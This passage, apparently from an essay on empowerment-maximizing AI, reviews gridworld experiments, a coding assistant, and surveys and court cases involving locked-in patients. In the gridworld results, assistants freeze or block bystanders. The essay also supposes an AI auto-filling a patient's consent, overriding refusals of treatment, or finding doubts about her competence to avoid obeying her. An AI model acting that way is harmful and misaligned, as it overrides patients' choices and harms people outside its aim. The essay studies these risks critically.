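An AI on a hospital ward might work for somebody other than the patient. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that assists a nurse and accidentally gets in a patient's way. To study such cases, they simulated a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal when they arrive. Boxes and walls stand in their way.

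Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither assistant gave any weight to the bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when it maximizes the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when it infers the user's goal |
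|---|---|---|
| Push boxes it is standing next to | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes it is standing next to | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In these percentages, Yang and colleagues count any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander only by accident could therefore lower their score in up to about half the layouts. The 96 per cent figure is far above that level, but the others are close to it or below it. The difference between the two aims was statistically significant only for the two kinds of assistant that could move any box.

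The individual layouts are more informative because they show how bystanders lost power. In one, an empowering assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run, while the bystander kept trying to get there. In another, the assistant rearranged the boxes, leaving a narrow gap, and stood in it. It had no information about the bystander's goal, so it had no reason to move until the user came that way.

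In the layout most like the locked-in woman's situation, a bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant can move any box from anywhere, so it could easily free the bystander. It learns to leave the box alone because the user's goal never appears in that corner and freeing the bystander does nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues describe this as disempowerment by omission. In Du and colleagues' grid, the empowering assistant freed a trapped person every time. The only important difference is that the trapped person in the earlier grid was the assistant's user.

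The goal-inferring assistant treated the trapped bystander even worse. The empowering assistant had some reason to consider the corner, because the user might go there, but the goal-inferring assistant had no reason to consider it.

The contrast was much greater when the assistant could freeze people. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Some of its good result may also come from being compared with a random assistant, which presumably freezes people now and then and is therefore easier to beat. This makes the 96 per cent for goal inference more striking.

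This shows that a helpful aim gives no protection to people outside it, and that new abilities can make the problem much worse. It doesn't show that an AI which follows people's wishes would be worse for the woman, because the goal-inferring assistant followed one person's wishes and ignored everyone else's.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Call a move a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The bystander ends up with less power than under the random assistant if

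$$\eta\,\delta > \epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is how many more trade-offs the trained assistant makes than the random one, with later moves counting for less. $\delta$ is the least the bystander loses from each trade-off, and $\epsilon$ is the most the bystander could gain from everything else. If the assistant makes ten extra trade-offs and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each, the bystander loses overall unless other effects add at least 2 bits. This is mostly bookkeeping, but it explains why a single bad layout doesn't settle whether the bystander loses overall, since that depends on how often the assistant takes the chance to make these trade-offs.

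These experiments had a serious gap because they could not detect an assistant disempowering someone who could not move between squares. The estimate of a person's empowerment was based on how much their first move affected which square they were on three steps later, so someone who could not move would score 0 with every assistant. An assistant could block that person's eye tracker for a whole day without reducing the score.

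Yang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to add the bystander's score to the user's and have the assistant maximize the sum. They used a separate set of 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96 per cent), compared with 27 to 56 per cent for empowering assistants in the main experiment, so the rate depends heavily on the layouts. When the assistant maximized the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

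Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has established the right weights for the two people, and that the assistant has to know what each bystander can do. If it didn't recognize the woman's eye movements as actions, it would behave as if it served only the user.

### Writing the predictable part

The assistant that has come closest to everyday use is *Empower*, the coding assistant from Ellis and colleagues. Its training uses a simple inequality to pick out text that is predictable enough for it to write. The information that a person's next piece of text carries about the finished program can't be greater than the uncertainty about what that text will be:

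$$I(\ell;\ell^{+}) \le H(\ell) \approx -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the text the programmer would write next, $\ell^{+}$ is the text after it, and $\hat{\pi}(\ell)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to $\ell$. If the model is nearly certain what comes next, the right-hand side is close to 0, so the programmer gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant write it. The converse doesn't hold, because the name of a variable may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program.

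Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by a language model instead of a human programmer. They cut each program at a random point and trained the assistant to continue it for as long as the probability of the whole continuation stayed above a threshold. In tests with a simulated programmer, they set the threshold at about 80 per cent. One of the three models they trained more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative.

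They then compared *Empower* with the same language model without the training, limited to short suggestions, in a study of 18 people. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. Each participant worked on one of two problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using *Empower* more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

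*Empower* made fewer suggestions than the other assistant, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they accepted. The version they used was much less cautious than the one in the simulation. It had learned from continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16, because people in a pilot study had preferred this.

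This is good evidence that some programmers like an assistant that stops early, but it may not apply to people who write very slowly. The other assistant's suggestions were about 39 characters longer on average. A fast typist can type that many in four seconds, and so loses very little time when a suggestion is shorter. The locked-in woman, spelling without prediction at 2.4 letters a minute, would need about 16 minutes to write them. She might well prefer a long guess that is often wrong, provided she can reject it with one look.

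She would also benefit from seeing fewer suggestions. Answering yes or no to each of the 208 would take her more than 17 minutes, which is longer than the session. In the simulated tests, one of Ellis and colleagues' scores weights writing a piece of text five times as heavily as reading it, but the ratio should be far higher for her.

It would be more worrying if designers used the same method for decisions about care. Ellis and colleagues described the method at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference as training on text the assistant is "confident every human would write". If the system estimated that 95 per cent of people in the woman's position would accept an implant, it would treat her answer as predictable, because 95 per cent is above even the strict threshold from the simulation, and fill in "yes". Little would be lost by the measure, since the answer of a person chosen at random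 carries only 0.29 bits, but it is the answer that matters most to the one person in 20 who would refuse.

In the coding study this could do no harm, because a suggestion had no effect until the programmer accepted it, and programmers rejected more than nine in ten. Ellis and colleagues do not propose using the method in medicine, but they expect future assistants to work out when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically, which would remove her chance to refuse.

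### How much control disabled people want

None of these studies set out to recruit disabled people. Other researchers have asked disabled people how much they want a robot to do for them, but the robots these participants tried were not trained to empower.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had a robotic arm feed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the fully automatic mode, the person chose a fruit and the robot did the rest. In the least automated mode, the person also decided whether the robot would spear the fruit straight or at an angle, when it would bring the fruit over, and in which of two ways it would offer it. Intermediate versions each automated one of these three decisions.

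The participants had no clear preference for the versions that made more decisions for them. Eight more people, who took part online by watching videos of an actor, seemed to lean towards the least automation when the robot made frequent mistakes, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few participants, these results don't show that users are indifferent. Some may have wanted more control and others less.

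The result is still a problem for an AI that counts options. With three fruits to choose from, the automatic mode gives a person 1.58 bits per bite, and asking about the two angles adds 2 bits. The AI would therefore always ask if its list of outcomes included the fork's angle. The locked-in woman would have to spend ten more seconds signalling before every mouthful, to settle something she may not care about. If the list left out the angle, the AI would never ask, even if she cared a great deal because one angle made her choke.

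She couldn't have taken part in the study. In the first of its two experiments, participants had to be able to use both a voice interface and a screen. In automatic mode, the robot also approached only after the participant opened their mouth. Participants with milder impairments expected more of the robot than those with severe ones, so even among these ten people, one group's views didn't reliably indicate the other's.

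*Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer wish for control. Ten power-wheelchair users, recruited at a sports event for American veterans, made popcorn twice with a robotic arm. The first time, software carried out the fine movements when the person touched a marker on a screen. The second time, the person did everything with a joystick.

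Working the joystick took more mental effort and led to more failures, but participants still preferred it and spoke of freedom and a sense of accomplishment. In a third round, they could ask for help at any time from a researcher playing the part of the software. Seven of the ten did so, for reasons such as tiredness or not being able to see the gripper. Some wanted information instead, such as whether the lid was centred over the jug.

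Neither of the main measures fully explains this preference. Channel capacity is higher with the joystick if every position of the arm counts as an outcome, but counting positions doesn't measure accomplishment. Goal-attainment power is higher with the software if the goal is popcorn, because the software succeeded more often. A robot that maximized goal-attainment power would have taken over from people who wanted to do the job themselves and were willing to fail sometimes.

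This finding may not apply to the woman. Seven of the ten participants could feed themselves with little or no help, all of them could work a joystick, and people who travel to a sports event may value doing things for themselves more than most. They also used the software first every time, so practice could have made the joystick seem better. Manual control can also be extremely slow. Styler and colleagues mention an experienced user of a similar arm who said picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take 45 minutes. One of their own participants was too exhausted to finish the joystick round.

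People with ALS are closer to her situation, because many of them will lose the movements they still have. In *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2022), 11 of them tried an early version of a robotic arm. Four thought it could make them more independent, and two had no preference between a robot and a human helper. People who steered the arm with their heads found it tiring to hold still and make so many small movements. An AI that counted only the positions they could reach would ignore this fatigue unless it reduced what they could do later.

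One participant said he would rather have a human carer, but that the robot's help would become very important to him if he could no longer speak. The robot would also increase his empowerment more in that case. If he can already bring about 1,024 outcomes by talking to a carer, a robot that adds 16 more increases his empowerment by about 0.02 bits. If he can only answer yes or no, the same robot increases it by about 3.2 bits.

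## What locked-in people report about their lives and about technology

When researchers have asked people with locked-in syndrome how their lives are going, most of those who answered have rated them as fairly good. A woman with the syndrome who can only look up for yes and down for no can send about 2 per cent as much information in a minute as an ordinary person. If having fewer options made a life worse in proportion, people with locked-in syndrome would be among the unhappiest people alive.

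Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named this pattern in *The disability paradox*. They interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected it to be poor. Both high and low ratings depended on whether people had a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relationships with those around them. Most of the 153 could presumably do far more than a locked-in person, so surveys of locked-in people are a harder test of the pattern.

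### Three surveys

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) ran the largest of these surveys, *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*. They wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with the syndrome, and 65 sent back answers complete enough to analyse. All 65 had been locked in for more than a year, and half of them for at least eight years. Each person rated their present life on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome.

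Forty-seven people (72 per cent) chose 0 or above, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy, and 18 chose a negative number. Counting 0 as happy is generous, since it is only halfway between a person's best and worst times. But the median was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the other, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff.

About half of these people reported severe restrictions in returning to normal life, only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40 per cent were dissatisfied with their social activities, but 82 per cent felt comfortable in their personal relationships. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia (7 per cent) wished for it, although it was illegal in France. Far more, 58 per cent, did not want anyone to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, including about half of the happy group. Bruno and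 colleagues admit that this makes the reports of happiness harder to interpret. Someone can be content with her life and still not want doctors to prolong it in an emergency, so an AI would have to ask about contentment and resuscitation separately.

Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) used the same scale in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. Sixty-seven members of the French association answered in 2007, and 39 of them answered again in 2013. Thirty people rated their lives both times. Eleven gave a higher rating the second time, ten the same and nine a lower one, so 70 per cent were stable or better.

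Having a feeding tube, a breathing tube, a catheter or chronic pain in 2007 had no significant relation to how people rated their lives in 2013. The 11 of the 39 who had got physically worse in the meantime averaged 0.8 on the scale, compared with 1.6 for the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But with only 39 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The two French surveys also aren't independent, because they recruited from the same association within about a year of each other and many of the same people probably answered both.

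People with ALS lose their movement gradually and know what is coming. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, visited 19 of them at home in Poland and interviewed each for three to four hours. All but one answered by blinking, with an eye tracker, or both. Eleven rated their lives above 0 on the scale and eight below it, a less positive result than in France. On a second questionnaire, each person named the five areas of life that mattered most to them and rated how satisfied they were with each. Seventeen of the 19 scored above the midpoint. Five people had clinically significant depression.

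The five people who scored 0 on a standard scale of physical function all rated their lives positively. The scale doesn't count eye movements, which these five could still use to answer questions, so they were not completely locked in. In everyday life, only one of the 19 used an eye tracker and the rest relied on blinking, so their capacity was close to that of the woman in the example.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

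Bruno and colleagues got no usable answers from 103 of the 168 people they invited. Of those who did give usable answers, 72 per cent were happy. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all 103 were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if all were happy. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure is probably below 72. People who returned the questionnaire without rating their lives had more pain and less education than those who completed it, and Bruno and colleagues suspect that the people who never replied may have been the worst off. In Poland, fewer than one in five of those contacted took part.

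Belonging to a patients' association also suggests a stable condition and some social life, and everyone in the Polish study lived with a carer, nearly always a close relative. The surveys therefore describe people who already have fairly good care. They provide little evidence about people who have no visitors, or about the first months after a stroke, when many patients die.

In the larger French survey, people who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner, perhaps because they got less vigorous treatment. Rousseau and colleagues' study helps distinguish between these explanations because it surveyed the same people twice. They recorded only two deaths in six years, but 28 of the original 67 people did not answer the second time, so the study could still have missed some unhappy people.

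Most of the French respondents needed a helper to fill in the form, and may not have wanted to complain in front of the person who washed and fed them. Bruno and colleagues asked helpers not to influence the answers, but could not check. The Polish interviews give some reassurance, because researchers questioned patients directly and separately asked carers to guess the answers. The carers thought the patients were significantly more depressed than the patients reported. They also guessed a lower quality of life, although that difference could be due to chance. If the French helpers had given their own opinions, the results would probably have been gloomier.

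Well-being ratings are hard to interpret because people who fall seriously ill often change how they judge their lives, which researchers call *response shift*. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of 13 studies, divides this shift into three parts. A person may use the scale differently, giving a 3 to a life she would once have rated −2. She may care about different things, such as conversation more than sport. Or she may change her idea of what a good life is.

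Only the first kind of shift makes the rating misleading. If a woman now cares more about conversation and has plenty of it, her life really is going better by her own standards. Bruno and colleagues tried to limit the first kind by tying the scale to each person's own memories. Memory can mislead too, but paralysed people may remember their past as happier than it was, which would lower their present ratings.

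In *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, Graham (2021) reviews research suggesting that a change in how patients use the rating scale cannot be the main reason they and outsiders disagree about patients' quality of life. Healthy people who imagine a disability think about what it would take away and forget how much would stay the same. They also underestimate how well they would adapt. Graham adds that even if some disabled people overrate their lives, it is very implausible that someone who reports a good life would be better off dead. Better surveys would not settle whether an AI should discount contentment that comes from adapting, which is the problem of adaptive preferences.

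### Happiness and the ability to communicate

Even after these corrections, the surveys show that a person with very little capacity need not have a bad life. If only half of locked-in people in France were happy, a score of 12 bits a minute would still be a very poor guide to how any one of them was doing.

The more modest claim that more capacity tends to make a locked-in person's life better is still plausible. In the larger French survey, 55 per cent of people had recovered some speech and 70 per cent could move a limb a little. Those with some speech were more likely to be happy, even after Bruno and colleagues adjusted for anxiety and the time since the stroke. Limb movement made no detectable difference. In the follow-up study, people who communicated with a yes-or-no code had a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for the others, and people who could drive an electric wheelchair seemed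 to do better than those who could not. Neither difference remained significant after Rousseau and colleagues adjusted for other factors, so the evidence is strongest for speech.

This pattern suits some versions of empowerment better than others. If empowerment counts the messages a person can send, regaining speech adds hundreds of bits a minute, while a slight movement of one finger adds few unless it works a switch. The finger may matter a great deal if empowerment counts positions of the body instead. The survey gives a reason to prefer counting messages. But speech may make people happy because it brings them company, and cheerful people may also work harder at speech therapy. Everything Bruno and colleagues measured, including anxiety, explained only 38 per cent of the variation in happiness.

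The best test would be to give people a way to communicate and see whether their lives improved. Yoshiki and colleagues describe an Italian study of 15 people who received communication aids about a month after a brain haemorrhage. Three months later, their mood and quality of life had improved, and their average anxiety had fallen from moderate to nearly normal. But they had also had three more months to get over the shock of the haemorrhage, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the aids.

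Someone who wants AI to maximize empowerment can accept all of this. Jacob Cannell, for example, argues that power helps people get whatever they want, which does not imply that people with little power are miserable. But the surveys are evidence against using an AI's empowerment score to measure how well someone's life is going. Health researchers have already made a similar mistake. The EQ-5D, a common questionnaire, covers moving around, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and any score below 0 is classed as worse than death. Yoshiki and colleagues report that three of the four Swedes whom Svernling and colleagues followed up scored below 0, although three of the four had called their quality of life good.

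An AI that tracked only what people can do could also miss suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people reported pain, which affected their sleep and thinking. Most of the 25 had not told clinical staff. A better way to communicate might help them report pain, but only if someone asked them about it.

### What people want from a device

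Many contented people still want to be able to do more. Branco, Pels and colleagues (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, visited 28 locked-in people in the Netherlands and asked them to imagine a brain-computer interface that worked perfectly. They ranked six possible uses in this order:

1. talking directly to people
2. private conversation and writing
3. general computer use
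4. controlling things around the home
5. expressing emotions
6. making art

This ranking matters when choosing which outcomes the AI should count. An AI that counted only the states of a woman's room, such as whether the lamp or the fan is on, would give her the use of technology that these people ranked fourth. It could raise her score to everyone else's level without enabling her to hold a conversation.

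The participants were less keen on the interfaces that existed at the time. Most thought these offered little beyond the equipment they already had, and many said they would consider one if it were as fast as that equipment. Eight of the ten who gave a view on where the sensors should go preferred a device outside the body to an implant. People with less remaining movement were more willing to consider an interface, and most of the others said they might if their condition got worse. A refusal may therefore depend on how well a person's current method works, and an AI would do well to ask again if that method began to fail.

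*Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* describes a man who learned to answer questions with all three systems, getting more than 70 per cent right with each, but still preferred having a partner go through a letter board with him. He did not want any of the three even as an extra, and would consider the brain-computer interface only if the letter board stopped working. An AI that maximized his options would try to give him all four methods, since an additional one can't lower his channel capacity as long as he can ignore it. He may have thought the systems were too unreliable to be worth the effort, or liked talking through a person.

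*What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?* (van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues, 2026) explains why a person might feel this way. It draws on interviews with eight people who had experienced the syndrome, including one who had recovered, as well as eight relatives and ten health professionals. The locked-in participants wrote their answers in their own time, over 23 to 79 days, in password-protected documents. This gave them more privacy than a questionnaire filled in by a carer, but it limited the study to people who could already write.

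Van Balen and colleagues think that researchers focus too much on the speed and accuracy of these devices, because communication is also how people recognise one another as persons. All eight participants had heard others talk about them instead of to them. One who used a brain-computer interface said, "I am no longer just a warm body in the room". A daughter whose mother had lost all movement said it had become harder to see her as a person. Relatives also suffered because conversation shrank to requests for a drink or a blanket, and because they spent their days acting as someone else's body or voice.

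But speed still mattered to 24 of the 26 people they interviewed. A joke that arrives three minutes late isn't funny, and a group conversation moves on before a slow speaker finishes. Channel capacity counts a late joke as much as a prompt one if it arrives within the time horizon. Goal-attainment power could account for the delay if its list of goals included making people laugh at the right moment.

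People also cared about reliability, but they disagreed about how much speed to give up for it. One woman had wanted her brain-computer interface to call for help quickly, while her daughter, who had to answer the calls, cared more about whether they were real. Suppose someone calls ten times a day and the device also goes off by mistake once an hour. Only 10 of the day's 34 alarms are real, so a tired carer may start to ignore them. The false alarms would then reduce the caller's power, even though they never altered a message she meant to send.

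Some of what participants missed would barely affect a score. One woman's husband had spoken a regional dialect with her throughout their life together, but his device spoke only standard Dutch, so he could no longer tell her in dialect that he loved her. A system that counted messages would record no loss, because he could still tell her. Others complained that a flat computer voice made them sound angry or spoiled their jokes. Tone can change a message's meaning, and a longer list of outcomes could include it, but only if someone first noticed that it mattered.

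### How fast the devices have become

The interfaces that Branco's participants found too slow have since improved greatly. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who has four small grids of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software identifies the sounds he intends and displays them as words on a screen, which a synthetic version of his old voice can read aloud. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, wrote almost two million words and kept a full-time job.

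| Method | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| The woman in the example, halving the alphabet for each letter | 0.5 |
| The man with ALS, repeating set sentences aloud | 31 |
| The man with ALS, mouthing set sentences silently | 50 |
| The man with ALS, in his own conversations | 56 |
| Two earlier speech implants | 62 and 78 |
| Natural conversation | 160 |

The figures for the earlier implants and for conversation come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The fastest earlier implant had a vocabulary of 1,024 words, while the man with ALS could use 125,000.

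Fifty-six words a minute comes to about 280 bits a minute, at five characters a word and 1 bit a character (the estimate behind the ordinary figure of 10 bits a second). That is 23 times what the woman can signal with her eyes and nearly half of the ordinary figure. The 280 bits is a little too high, because the system makes mistakes. The man marked 53 per cent of his sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. He could also move a cursor at 2.9 bits a second, or 174 bits a minute.

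He chose to mouth words silently because it took less effort than speaking aloud. In tests, mouthing was also faster but less accurate, with 96.5 per cent of words correct instead of more than 99. He still got about 48 correct words a minute, compared with 30 when speaking aloud, so an AI maximizing his channel capacity would probably have made the same choice. But it would have chosen mouthing for the speed, and if speaking aloud had been faster, it would have told him to keep doing that no matter how much it tired him.

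His use of the system rose most when the rules changed. At first a research assistant had to be present, and he averaged 3.7 hours a day. Once his carers could connect him, he averaged 9.5. At 56 words a minute, all his words would have taken about 580 hours, or 15 per cent of the total hours of use. For much of the rest he was using the cursor, listening to other people or leaving the system idle. Having it available when he wanted to speak seems to have mattered more to him than using it constantly, which fits what van Balen's participants said about a device that works in only one room.

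This man was not locked in. He could still move his face and make sounds, though few people could understand him. His electrodes record from the brain's surface layer, which a brainstem stroke usually spares, so a similar implant might work for the locked-in woman, but one man's success isn't enough to show that it would. He also needs wires through his skull and about 20 minutes of help each day to connect them. Paradromics (2026), a company that makes brain implants, announced in September that a woman with motor neurone disease had used its fully implanted system to talk to her grandchildren by phone. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a system at the University of California, Davis, produces speech with a 10-millisecond delay, and that a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94 per cent. Implants are also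 beginning to restore tone, and a former singer with ALS used one to sing a scale.

For people with ALS, an implant can also protect against losing the ability to communicate if their eye control fails. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes a patient who used one for seven years, at first alongside an eye tracker and later, as eye control failed, as the only means of communication. An AI that looked only a few months ahead would have put little value on the implant at the start, when the eye tracker still worked.

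### People with no movement left

None of these surveys includes anyone in the completely locked-in state, because participants have to be able to answer. In a since-retracted 2017 paper, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported that four people with ALS, who had lost or were losing their last movements, could answer yes-or-no questions through changes in blood oxygen in the brain, with about 70 per cent accuracy, and that their answers about their quality of life were mostly positive. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in 2019, after an investigation by the German Research Foundation faulted how the team had recorded and reported its data. The paper is therefore no longer evidence that completely locked-in people are content, and its retraction does not show that they are unhappy.

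Members of the same group later tried electrodes inside the brain instead. *Spelling Interface Using Intracortical Signals in a Completely Locked-in Patient* (Chaudhary et al., 2022) describes a man with ALS who could no longer control even his eyes. The system played a tone whose pitch followed the activity of his brain cells, and he learned to raise or lower it (training also described in *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms*). The system then read out letters, and he held the tone high to accept one or low to reject it. He spelled about one character a minute and used the device to ask for food and to send a loving message to his young son.

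At 1 bit a character, his rate was about 1 bit a minute, a twelfth of the locked-in woman's. He produced intelligible sentences on fewer than half of the days when he tried to spell freely. His case is good evidence that someone with no movement at all can communicate, but a single case can't show how many others could learn to do the same.

Brain scans provide some independent support. Graham describes a patient whom doctors had believed unconscious for 12 years. By imagining different activities in a scanner, he correctly answered questions about his name, where he was and who looked after him. He also answered that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television. His condition came from a brain injury, so his mind may have worked differently from that of someone with locked-in syndrome, but a system that counted only movements would also have given him a score of 0.

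A person who can only answer yes or no can still report how her life is going, because four answers are enough to choose any of the 11 whole-number ratings on the scale used in the French surveys. But if each answer has a 70 per cent chance of being read correctly, all four will be right only 24 per cent of the time. A completely locked-in person would need a more reliable signal, or many repetitions, before anyone could trust her rating.

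## What medicine has done: refusals and rationing

For decades, doctors and health officials have made the two main kinds of decision the AI would face: offering people treatment that would let them do more, and dividing money among patients who would gain different amounts from it. Their records show how people respond to such offers, and what happens when an institution has a reason to prefer one response. But the records are only indirect evidence of what an AI would do, because doctors care about more than their patients' options and are accountable to courts.

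### Why people turn down added capacity

Surgeons can move a working tendon or nerve in the arm of someone with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) so that the person can pinch or straighten an elbow. People with tetraplegia often say they would most like to regain the use of their hands, yet in the United States only a small minority of those who could benefit have the surgery. Much of this gap exists because people never meet a surgeon who offers the operation, not because they refuse it. Those who decline often point to the recovery, which can mean weeks in a splint, unable to push a wheelchair or get into bed without help.

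An AI that added up bits of empowerment over the years would give this objection little weight. Suppose surgery would cut a man's score from 6 bits to 2 for three months and then raise it to 7 for 20 years. He would lose the equivalent of 1 bit for a year and gain 20 times as much. But if he has nobody to lift him during those three months, refusing is sensible. He might accept if the AI found him a carer first.

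Some Deaf adults decline on principle to get cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve. They use a sign language, belong to a community built around it, and do not think their deafness needs repair, so a cheaper or safer implant would not change their minds.

Other families may want the implant but object to the conditions attached to it. According to *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a group representing educators of deaf people told HHS during drafting that some children's hospitals will give a child an implant only if the parents promise to give up sign language and schools for the deaf. HHS replied that this condition could be unlawful if it had no medical purpose. An empowerment-maximizing AI would probably oppose it too, since a child with two languages can talk to more people.

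People with ALS may have to decide whether to go onto a ventilator when their breathing fails. Connected through the windpipe, it can keep them alive for years, often long enough for them to become locked in. Commonly quoted estimates put the share who go onto one at around 30 per cent in Japan and at a few per cent or less in the United States and Britain. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what doctors recommend, who pays for home nursing and whether a patient can later have the machine switched off, since people in these countries are unlikely to differ so much in how they value their lives.

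Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues interviewed 19 locked-in people with ALS in Poland. Seventeen used such a ventilator, and the other two had declined it and breathed with the help of a mask. Twelve of the 17 had gone onto it in an emergency, seven of them with no information beforehand. All 17 would choose it again, and those who had not planned it were no more depressed than those who had.

This is weak evidence for overriding refusals, even though people seem to endorse the ventilator once they have it. The 12 had not refused it, people who refused and died could not take part in the study, and Polish law gave those on the ventilator no way to stop.

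Doctors' expectations can also push patients towards refusing. *Locked Out* (Johansson, Soekadar and Clausen, 2017) cites a survey of 154 German neurologists, in which 10 per cent said doctors should always limit life-sustaining treatment for locked-in people, 81 per cent said in some circumstances, and 9 per cent said never. A patient whose doctor favours limiting treatment may hear the offer of a ventilator as a warning. An empowerment-maximizing AI would usually favour treatment, so patients' present decisions are a poor guide to how they would answer it.

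### Ms B

English judges have ruled on a refusal that involved nearly all of these reasons. In February 2001 a bleed in the spinal cord left a senior social worker paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She had signed a living will in 1999, but her doctors told her it was not specific enough to let them withdraw the ventilator. An operation in March restored her speech and head movement. She then asked the hospital to switch the ventilator off.

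The High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) sets out what followed. In April two psychiatrists at the hospital found that she had the mental capacity to decide. Staff began preparing to switch off the machine and agreed to give her three days to say goodbye. One psychiatrist then changed her report to say that Ms B lacked capacity, the other did the same, and the hospital cancelled the preparations. In August an independent psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The hospital accepted this but still did not switch off the machine.

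Instead it offered "one-way weaning". Over about three weeks, staff would reduce the number of breaths the ventilator supplied and would not increase it again if she struggled. She had less than a 1 per cent chance of breathing unaided, so weaning would almost certainly have meant a slower death, and she refused it. The judge later concluded that the plan seemed designed to help the staff rather than her.

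Ms B also refused a place in a spinal rehabilitation unit, which would have taught her to use assistive technology. She agreed that it would improve her life and help her communicate, but said the improvement was not enough for her to want it. She understood the offer of added capacity and clearly refused it. Access still played a part. She told the court that she would have tried rehabilitation six months earlier, when no place was available. She had told a surgeon that she had no supportive family and might end up alone with carers or in a nursing home. She also feared that it would be very hard to get the ventilator withdrawn once she was in a unit.

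Ms B's doctors liked and respected her, and the case distressed them. One, who had treated her for a year, said she would find it very difficult to turn off the machine. Another felt that Ms B was asking her to kill a patient.

The best argument against Ms B came from a spinal injury surgeon. He had known patients who, soon after their injury, asked to die and were later grateful that doctors had ignored their requests. In his view, she needed up to two years of rehabilitation and life outside hospital before she could make an informed decision. By that standard, nobody could refuse rehabilitation without first going through it. He conceded that none of the patients in his own study had gone home still dependent on a ventilator. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, replied that people often have to make grave decisions without having experienced the consequences.

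He may have been right about most patients. If so, ignoring early refusals would leave the majority glad of it but force the rest to live for years in a way they had clearly rejected. Butler-Sloss did not weigh one group against the other. She said the case was "not about the best interests of the patient but about her mental capacity". A competent patient who has the relevant information is entitled to refuse treatment, even if everyone else thinks she is wrong.

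In March 2002 Butler-Sloss ruled that Ms B had been competent since August and that the hospital had treated her unlawfully since then. The judge warned of a "benevolent paternalism" that overlooks the autonomy of severely disabled people. The Independent's *Miss B* reports that Butler-Sloss awarded symbolic damages of £100. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilator, and she died that April.

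An AI that scored death at 0 would have kept the ventilator running and sent her to rehabilitation. English law stopped the hospital because it gives patients a veto, which the empowerment objective lacks. But she waited almost a year after her formal request for a ruling.

The veto also depended on the finding that she was competent. Tom Sensky, a psychiatrist who assessed her for the court, said that her doctors had started from her decision, which they could not accept, when they should have started by assessing her ability to make it. The law partly encourages this, because it requires greater capacity for more serious decisions. An AI that would lose bits by obeying a refusal would have a reason to find doubts about the person's competence, even if it could not openly override the refusal.

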